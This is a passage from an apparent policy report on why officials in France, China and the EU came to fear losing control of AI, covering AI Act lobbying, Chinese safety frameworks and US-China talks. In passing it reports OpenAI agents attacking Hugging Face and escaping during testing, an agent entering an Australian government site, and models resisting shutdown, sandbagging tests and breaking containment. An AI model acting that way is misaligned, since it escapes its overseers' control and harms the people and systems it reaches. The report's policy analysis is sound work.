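The survey is a useful baseline because it closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. Surveying the same people again could show whether a visible failure made them more afraid, and whether fear rose more among those who had been calm.

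### Surveys of other officials and legislators

No survey appears to have asked officials or legislators in other countries how likely humans are to lose control of AI, though some have covered related subjects.

In 2023, the pollster YouGov surveyed British members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* found that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* describes another Appraise survey of more than 100 MPs, in which 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Neither result is much evidence of how MPs view loss of control, since an MP can be optimistic about AI in hospitals and still fear that a future system will escape.

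The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton surveyed 105 US federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in April 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, 79% were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up cyberattacks. While 58% said their agencies were using or piloting AI agents, only 28% were highly confident that they could do so securely. Booz Allen sells services to the government and benefits if agencies feel unprepared, but adversaries were also the top concern in IST's results.

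The University of Queensland (2026) and MIT surveyed 272 AI experts from several countries, including some in government. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The experts could count an event as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion, while IST's threshold was 10 million deaths. So although the experts sound far more alarmed than IST's respondents, we can't tell from these surveys whether officials worry less than experts do.

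There is also some evidence that legislators can become alarmed without a lab's help. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* later reported that 11 MPs from three parties, including two who had signed up to the group's campaign, had backed an amendment that treated superintelligence as a possible national security threat. Parliamentarians who agree to such a briefing may already be worried, and 11 is a small fraction of the 650 MPs. But the 11 MPs did not need access to an unreleased model to reach that position, and campaigners could give the same briefing in a country with no frontier lab.

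## France: a host that resisted the alarm

While Sunak was hosting the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the French government was trying to keep binding rules for large AI models out of the European Union's AI Act. France hosts Mistral, which makes Europe's most advanced models but has stayed behind the leading American labs. French officials were therefore close to a developer, and until the autumn of 2026 President Emmanuel Macron showed little public fear of losing control of AI. But Mistral's leaders were not afraid either, and France badly wanted to catch up, so it is hard to tell why officials were calm.

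### The fight over the AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed obligations for developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Spain, which chaired the talks between member states, then proposed a scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the scheme was resisted in November by Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their own AI companies.

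France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*).

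Macron made the same argument in public. On 17 November he told a start-up event that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, 2023). After negotiators agreed on the Act in December, he said in Toulouse that it was not a good idea. He said that France was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" (Brussels Signal, 2023) and that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

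A law that covers only uses of AI can't do much about loss of control. It applies once somebody uses a model, for example in hiring or medicine, but a system can escape earlier, during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Neither Macron's remarks nor the reported contents of the joint paper mention this possibility. French officials may have considered it privately and judged it too unlikely to matter, which was a defensible view in 2023.

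### Who met whom

| Date in 2023 | Contact or statement |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Arthur Mensch and two colleagues found Mistral |
| June | Macron, asked about the AI Act, says the priority is to accelerate |
| About July | Mistral meets Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department |
| October | French, German and Italian officials meet technology companies |
| 16 November | Mensch says the law should regulate uses, not models |
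| 17 November | Macron says the same |
| By 20 November | The press reports on the joint paper |
| 11 December | Macron criticises the finished deal in Toulouse |

Much of this comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It also describes a dinner that Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace for Mistral and another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce something based on it the next. The group doesn't date the dinner or identify the announcement, so the remark shows that Macron listened to start-ups, but not that Mistral changed his mind about the AI Act.

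Mistral's closest link to the government was Cédric O. He had helped found Macron's party, advised him on the digital economy and served as digital minister until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), which records his testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. O and Mensch also sat on the committee that advised the prime minister on generative AI.

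France's transparency authority had barred O for three years from lobbying his former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. A centrist senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused him and Mistral of influencing the government to weaken the Act. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, denied the allegations and said it was the authority's job to prevent conflicts of interest (Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*).

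O told the inquiry in May 2026 that his positions had not changed "by an iota". That could be consistent with his saying, as a minister, that Europe needed more regulation. He still wants strict rules for risky uses, including AI for children, which would burden the education company he now runs, but he objects to rules triggered by the computing power used to train a model. His account of the timing is less convincing. He said the provisions he opposed had appeared in September 2023, but Parliament had proposed its obligations three months earlier.

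He also told the inquiry that the European Commission had rushed to regulate large models after "Elon Musk's letter" about systemic risks, presumably the pause letter of March 2023. So he knew that alarm lay behind the rules, but still thought they made no sense. He said that the law forbids hitting people with hammers, but nobody regulates the hammers themselves. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. She was talking about social media algorithms, but her point applies even better to AI agents.

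The opponents of binding rules won substantial concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory says most of the obligations Parliament had proposed were dropped, leaving transparency rules for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those above a computing threshold that only GPT-4 met at the time. Mensch later called the result "perfectly manageable".

### The Paris summit

France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in February 2025, but Macron called it the AI *Action* Summit and used it to attract investors. He announced nearly $113 billion of private investment in French AI, according to RNBO's *France seeks AI boom, urges EU investment in the sector* (2025). He also promised simpler regulation and said that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" (Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*).

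The participants' declaration was about "sustainable and inclusive" AI. According to Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit*, 61 countries, including China and India, adopted the declaration, and its commitments included a platform for AI in the public interest. The declaration acknowledged the safety work of the earlier summits but, unlike the Bletchley declaration, did not warn of catastrophic harm or of problems in controlling AI. The delegates could have drawn on the first *International AI Safety Report*, which discusses loss of control and had come out less than two weeks earlier.

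Britain and the United States did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. That could mean Britain was more worried than France, though not signing also suited a government that wanted good relations with Trump. The American reasons are easier to guess, since RNBO had reported doubts that the United States would sign while it was cutting diversity and inclusion programmes, and Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation.

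France still did some work on AI safety. Ten days before the summit, the government created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, to coordinate the work of existing agencies. Its tasks included analysing systemic risks to national security. In September 2025 a French nonprofit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, helped to organise an international appeal for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The nonprofit took a different view of the danger from Macron, although both were in a country with a national AI champion.

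### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the parliamentary inquiry asked Mensch whether the model was as powerful as people said. Its chairman mentioned that Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency, had not used the model himself. Mensch didn't say whether he had used it. He accused an American competitor of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said that hacking abilities were rising in a "linear and predictable" way at every company at once (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)).

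British testers had reason to disagree, because the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete in their tests had been doubling every few months, which is not linear growth. French legislators were asking the head of Mistral, a lab that trailed the frontier, to judge a rival's model, and he had a commercial interest in the answer. Hosting Mistral gave the legislators an expert to consult, but it did not give them access to the model that had frightened Washington.

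Mensch held to his view after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In October he blamed such incidents on poor design and supervision, and said AI was still software that its operators could disconnect. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that he also considered the concentration of power in two or three companies a bigger risk. He is partly right about the causes, since the British institute blamed some of its own trouble on a faulty prompt and open internet access. His point that operators can disconnect AI is less reassuring, because OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, and Mistral can't disconnect the models it gives away for anyone to run on their own machines.

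Macron's public position did change. In November 2025 he worried that voters would ask chatbots whom to vote for (CNews, *«Pour qui dois-je voter, ChatGPT ?»*, 2025), and in February 2026 he defended European rules mainly as a way to protect children. In September, when he received Pope Leo XIV, he called for an international body to stop a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models. He also spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej. Socialist Party leader Olivier Faure wanted a French public body to test AI systems before they went on sale.

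By mid-November Macron was saying that the growing worry about losing control of AI was justified. He proposed auditing and certifying AI before release, "roughly as we do with toys". This was a major change from his position in 2023, because certifying a model in advance means regulating the technology itself. However, the remarks come from the Ukrainian outlet Focus, which took them from excerpts of a video, and he had not turned the proposal into law. Certification modeled on toys may also be less strict than it sounds, since European manufacturers can certify many toys themselves.

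A meeting of EU leaders in Dublin a few days earlier probably influenced Macron too. The leaders heard from both Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave them a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Macron then praised Mistral as one of the world's few frontier developers, but he sounded more like Hinton than Mensch on loss of control.

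### Did officials take their view from Mistral?

The simplest version of the overconfidence view, that pride in a national champion made officials feel safe, has little support in France. Macron was proud of Mistral, and in Toulouse he called its record fundraising "truly French genius" (French Tech Journal). But he was confident that Mistral could compete, and does not seem to have claimed that Mistral or anyone else knew how to control very advanced AI.

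Officials may have adopted the opinions of the researchers nearest to them. In 2023 the heads of three labs warned Sunak about existential threats, and he repeated the warning. Mistral's founders thought the danger was exaggerated, and Macron didn't mention it. If so, hosting a lab can make a government more or less afraid, depending on how worried the researchers it knows are.

The best evidence for this is how closely Macron's words matched Mensch's. On 16 November 2023, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Mensch compared foundation models to programming languages. He argued that governments ban malware but not the languages people write it in, and concluded that "we regulate usage". Macron said much the same the next day. Both men later also expressed worries about American companies' influence on voters and the concentration of power.

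But Macron may not have got these ideas from Mensch. The distinction between uses and technology was older than Mistral, since the original draft of the AI Act sorted systems by use. The German developer Aleph Alpha was pressing the same point on its own government. Macron warned about elections three months before Mensch told an interviewer that AI's real danger was its influence on how people think and vote, and that extreme risks were "science fiction" (the Greek newspaper Ta Nea). But Mensch had already been talking in 2024 about how models shape culture, so either man could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on ideas common in France. O also brought experience and opinions from his time as a minister to Mistral.

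Macron had also heard from the more worried labs. Altman visited France on the same European trip that took him to Downing Street. But those labs' message was inconsistent. Corporate Europe Observatory lists OpenAI and Google among the companies that lobbied against the Parliament's rules.

Mensch's career suggests that researchers near the frontier do not all think alike. He spent nearly three years at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive was among those who warned Sunak. Mistral's leaders seem to have become more impressed by AI without becoming more afraid of it. In 2024 Mensch compared the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to wanting to create God (TecnoAndroid's *Scetticismo e dubbi sull’IAG per il CEO di Mistral* (2024)). By May 2026 his co-founder Guillaume Lample expected such systems "very soon", but he feared that Europe would have no access to them, as tportal's *Šef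 europskog AI diva proturječi Papi* reports.

An official should have learned little from their calm in any case. Suppose a lab that is trying to catch up plays down the danger with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it isn't, because it needs investors and light rules either way. The official in the earlier invented example, who starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is real, should then lower it only to about 4.7%. If French officials lowered their estimates by much more than that after talking to Mistral, they trusted it too much, but there is no record of what they believed beforehand.

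France's wish to catch up explains its resistance to the rules better than Mistral's influence does. In the summer of 2022, before Mistral existed, one of its future advisers proposed a state-backed AI nonprofit because he feared Europe would fall behind, according to Fortune. Macron called for acceleration when the company was less than two months old, and his stated reasons were nearly always about competition. Italy, which had no comparable developer, signed the joint paper too. France would probably have opposed strict rules in 2023 even if Mensch had been as worried as Amodei.

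Catching up doesn't explain why Macron's language changed in 2026, though, because France was still behind. In September, Mensch had answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Don't pace" (TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*). Two months later, Macron endorsed a fear that Mensch, the head of France's leading lab, had just dismissed on national radio. Mistral may have helped keep loss of control off the French agenda for three years, but its confidence didn't stop Macron from changing his mind after other labs' systems visibly misbehaved.

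## China: near-frontier labs under a different kind of state contact

Chinese officials have more power over their AI companies than officials in any other host country do. They can keep a chatbot off the market, and the leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, must assist the state whenever it asks. But those developers trail the best American labs, and Chinese officials are outsiders to the American models that caused the most alarm in 2026.

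Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI since 2023, and Xi Jinping did so in July 2026. Little in the public record suggests that Chinese companies gave them this fear. A small group of scientists and news about American models seem to have influenced them more, though most of what officials hear about AI is secret.

### What regulators look for

Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and submit a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The CAC can refuse registration, so unlike British testers, it doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill.

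The assessment mostly covers a model's outputs. Wasil and Durgin quote requirements issued in 2024 by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A company has to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. The company also has to watch for long-term risks and treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. "Treat with caution" is much vaguer than the rule about prompts, which is precise enough to enforce.

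In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden back doors and the strength of safeguards (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. Through this kind of contact, officials could learn a lot about a model's political answers without learning whether it can copy itself.

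Party leaders also meet company heads. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and one with Xi four weeks later. Official accounts of both meetings were about the economy and private business. There is no public record of Liang raising the dangers of AI at either meeting.

Officials hear from researchers through a third channel, state-backed laboratories and universities, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Two of the best-known senior scientists are at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. They understand the technology about as well as a commercial lab's staff but don't depend on chatbot sales.

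### The scientists sound more worried than the founders

The heads of the leading American labs have warned about extinction and asked for a slowdown, but Chinese founders rarely do. In his few interviews, Liang has discussed original research, open-source models and his goal of building AGI, but hardly mentioned whether people could control it. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he was mainly worried about jobs. Zhipu AI is a partial exception, because it signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

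The founders' silence is weak evidence that they are calm, because a Chinese founder who said his model might escape human control would risk trouble with the regulator that registers the model.

Scientists have been more outspoken, some since well before ChatGPT. Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates the first public concern among China's elite scientists to about 2020. That year Fang Binxing, known for his part in building China's internet censorship system, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In 2021 Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI and how to control them. Yao said in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* followed the comments of three leading scientists over several years and found the scientists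 broadly reasonable about the dangers but sometimes vague about the details.

Chinese and American experts seem to worry about much the same things, according to Wasil and Durgin's comparison. Both groups described intelligence explosions, self-replication and AI that escapes human control. The main difference was that the Chinese material also covered illegal political content.

Wasil and Durgin's method could hardly have produced a very different answer, though, because they looked for public statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. For China, they combined the term for AGI with words such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They themselves describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential catastrophe as an influential minority.

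Wasil and Durgin quote five American statements on safety, including one from the head of a frontier lab, Amodei, but none of their seven Chinese statements comes from a company head. Three come from TC260 and the rest from scientists, including Zhang, who said it might have been better never to discover uranium and suggested that AI was similar. Wasil and Durgin gave priority to Chinese officials and the academics who advise them, so they may have missed some founders. Still, the pattern fits what Chinese founders have said elsewhere, and any frightening account of AI that officials in Beijing have heard probably came from academics rather than founders.

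### Official words, 2023 to 2025

| Date | Text or event | What it contains about control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun's speech to the UN Security Council | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and people must be able to stop it |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China accepts that "unintended issues of control" could cause substantial risks |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Communist Party's Third Plenum | A call for a system to oversee AI safety, with no mention of losing control |
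| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI escaping human control is a possible future risk |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Xi wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle |

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the ambassador's speech. MIRI wants governments to cooperate on AI and was looking for encouraging statements, so its list is a poor guide to how often Chinese officials express this fear. Many of the speakers were also addressing foreign audiences, at the United Nations, in Davos or at international conferences in China.

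The party's own texts are vaguer. The Third Plenum, a meeting of a few hundred senior party members, put AI oversight in a passage on public safety alongside natural disasters and food safety. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so this oversight could cover anything from censorship to a rogue model. At the Politburo session nine months later, Xi told the party's top leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But he spent much of the session on making China self-reliant in chips and software.

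The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose first version TC260 released on 9 September 2024, is more specific. Its list of risks includes, near the end, the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. SESEC (2024), a European standards project in China, reproduces the official English text.

In the second version, the drafters gave loss of control more prominence. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, which he called a "major leap" (China Daily (2025)). According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

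These would be hard to use on the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The drafters worried about open models mainly because criminals might adapt them and because flaws in one model could spread to others built on it.

The phrase "loss of control" can also refer to people misusing AI. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage in which the drafters warned of "loss of control" over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could learn about these weapons from a chatbot. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, finds both this danger and that of an AI evading its creators in the framework.

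None of this was binding on developers. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version, which is guidance, not law. Sheehan and Singer thought China might turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would, as it had already done for labels on AI-generated content. They concluded that the government still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

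China also gained something resembling a safety institute in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders include Yao, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and MIRI reports that all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. It is less clear how much the state relies on them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that the association faced substantial domestic challenges. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation promoted by Beijing to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Although the association represents China abroad, it may have little influence over Chinese labs.

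### Mythos from the outside

Chinese officials had no special access to Mythos, the model that alarmed Vance and Bessent in April 2026. Semafor noted that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it. But officials cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said Mythos had alarmed both Beijing and Washington, and that this prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

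In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a magazine on internet policy that Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model had brought hacking into an age of "AI against AI", and that they put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk (HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). This was one of six dangers he listed. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours, and others included leaks of secret data and American restrictions on technology. None of the six, as summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), was that AI might escape human control.

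News outlets reported Chen's article on 14 September, the same day that TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In a preface on recursive self-improvement, the drafters ask whether AI's speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. According to MIRI, the drafters also discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment. The best-known breakouts of that summer involved American models.

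On a single day, a minister responsible for catching spies left out the danger that the standards committee had included in its preface. Similarly, officials in Washington feared the harm their own departments would have to deal with.

The third version is also more practical. Its appendix on AI agents, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, calls for giving each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, asking a human to approve risky actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. These are sensible precautions against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But the drafters also list foreign export controls as an inherent AI safety risk and call innovation their first priority.

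At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is always under human control. He was considerably more direct than he had been in April 2025. The attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to be the reason, because he spoke one day after the company disclosed it and four days before OpenAI said publicly that its own agents were responsible.

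The Foreign Ministry's statement of 15 September is easier to trace because it was a reply to reporters, who had asked about warnings from American AI researchers, including Coxon and Hubinger. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had "noted recent remarks by some in the US AI industry" and wanted stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). The American warnings explain why he spoke that day, but they don't show whether he or anyone above him was afraid.

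### Talking to the Americans

Scholars and former officials kept up unofficial meetings, known as Track 2 talks, while the Chinese and U.S. governments were hardly discussing AI. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao writes that Track 2 talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biology, but she names cyberattacks and biological misuse as the two risks that most deserve attention.

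Three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to talk about loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they had substantive conversations with researchers, officials and people from industry, and that they found a basis for structured dialogue. It doesn't quote any of the Chinese participants, so we can't tell whether the officials were worried or only being polite.

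The US and Chinese governments had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he urged Trump's team to continue the talks but found them uninterested until Mythos appeared. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new dialogue. Bessent described it as a way to keep models from non-state actors and said the Chinese were substantially behind (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

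*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes two conditions that Chinese state television set out before the next round of talks. Negotiators should separate real security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules were binding on American companies. The second condition sounds like an excuse, but it is also fair, because the U.S. testing framework was secret and voluntary.

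On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to convene by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

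By 10 November, Bessent had broadened his stated aims. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

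When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent announced only one specific result, an agreement that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, it limits only what people delegate to AI. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

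### Where the worry came from

The capability of Chinese labs doesn't explain the timing well. Zhang Jun gave his "wild horse" speech in July 2023, and a year later Wasil and Durgin wrote that most Chinese models still lagged quite a bit behind. The spread of Chinese open models after R1 clearly influenced the second framework, but mostly its passages on misuse. Xi's language became stronger as Chinese models improved, and Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 in the month he spoke in Shanghai. But American models were improving at the same time, so we can't tell from his speeches which mattered to him.

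Scientists' arguments fit the early dates better. Yi Zeng signed both 2023 public letters and briefed the Security Council at the same meeting as the ambassador. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed joint statements on existential risk with Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers. But the influence was not only foreign, since Gao and Fang had made similar arguments in China years earlier.

News from America best explains several events of 2026, including the revival of the talks and Guo's remarks. Chinese officials became alarmed about Mythos without having access to it, which is evidence that a government doesn't have to be close to a model to fear it. But Chen feared an American weapon, and a government can fear that without believing that AI can escape its makers.

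Diplomacy could also explain all of these statements. China gives up little by calling for human control, and doing so supports its case for global rules under the United Nations and might slow the country that is ahead. But diplomacy can't be the only motive, because TC260 launched its frameworks at a domestic cybersecurity event, and Sheehan and Singer judged the second framework to be mainly for Chinese readers. France was also behind, and its president responded for years by calling for acceleration.

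The overconfidence view may apply to China in a different form. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the Communist Party believes its own labs are under control and expects an uncontrollable model to come from a reckless American company. The center cites no Chinese official for this claim. If the center is right, party leaders are mistaking power over companies for power over models, which is particularly easy to do when the government can summon any founder to a meeting.

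We can't properly test either view in China, because the most important evidence is secret. The Politburo does not publish its briefings, and the CAC does not publish what it learns from companies. Reporters in Washington could piece together an argument between Bessent and Sacks from people who wanted to talk. There may have been a similar argument in Beijing, but outsiders have seen only the final statements. We don't know whether any Chinese official has watched an unreleased model misbehave, or what Xi believed about AI before he first heard from a scientist.

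A change in the registration rules would be better evidence than another speech that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI. The CAC could refuse to register a model until its developer had tested whether the model can copy itself or resist shutdown. It already has the legal power to refuse registration, which British ministers still lack, but it has used that power mainly to control what chatbots say.

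## Governments without a frontier lab: the European Union, Canada and Australia

If governments without a frontier lab also fear losing control of AI, then hosting a lab isn't necessary for that fear. The European Union addressed loss of control in its rules for AI developers in 2025. Canada is home to two of the most prominent scientists who warn about losing control of AI, and an American lab's agent got into a government website in Australia. These three stand out because they did something visible, so a fair comparison also needs a calmer government. New Zealand is a good choice because it routinely publishes its Cabinet papers.

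### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

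The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory it covers to examine four risks: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that the code's definition covers cases where people lose control and later regain it. Yoshua Bengio led the report and helped write the code, so the difference probably reflects the purpose of each document. A regulator wants companies to look for early cases they can still fix.

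For each of the four risks, a company has to work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must do all this before putting the model on the European market. It also has to estimate when its future models will reach the next level of risk. It must send its safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules.

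Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is about as safe as a model that has already been through the process. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and they should guard against the model deliberately underperforming on tests.

The main weakness of the EU's rules is that companies set their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. But they have to justify those decisions to a regulator, which has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover since August 2026. Neither Biden's executive order nor the four American senators' licensing plan went as far as the EU's rules on loss of control.

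### How the risk got into the code

Developers had a lot of contact with the people drafting the code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but only model developers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs, which began in October 2024. The Commission promised all participants minutes of these workshops.

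*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, cites sources who say the other participants never received the minutes. Fifteen American companies were invited to the workshops, nearly half the total. Other participants mostly submitted questions online and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied anyone had received "structural favouring".

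The companies used their access mainly to fight other parts of the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the next draft made it optional. Loss of human oversight was already on the mandatory list. An anonymous source at a nonprofit said the industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but much less than the copyright rules. The companies may have agreed that loss of control was a serious risk, or they may have found it easy to accept because OpenAI and Anthropic already covered it in their own safety policies.

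The idea was already in the AI Act, so the companies probably didn't introduce it in these workshops. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The quoted phrase matches the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. So European lawmakers seem to have taken at least their wording from a summit in a country with a frontier lab.

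A government can evidently get expert advice on losing control of AI without hosting the companies that build it. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to found Britain's AI Safety Institute.

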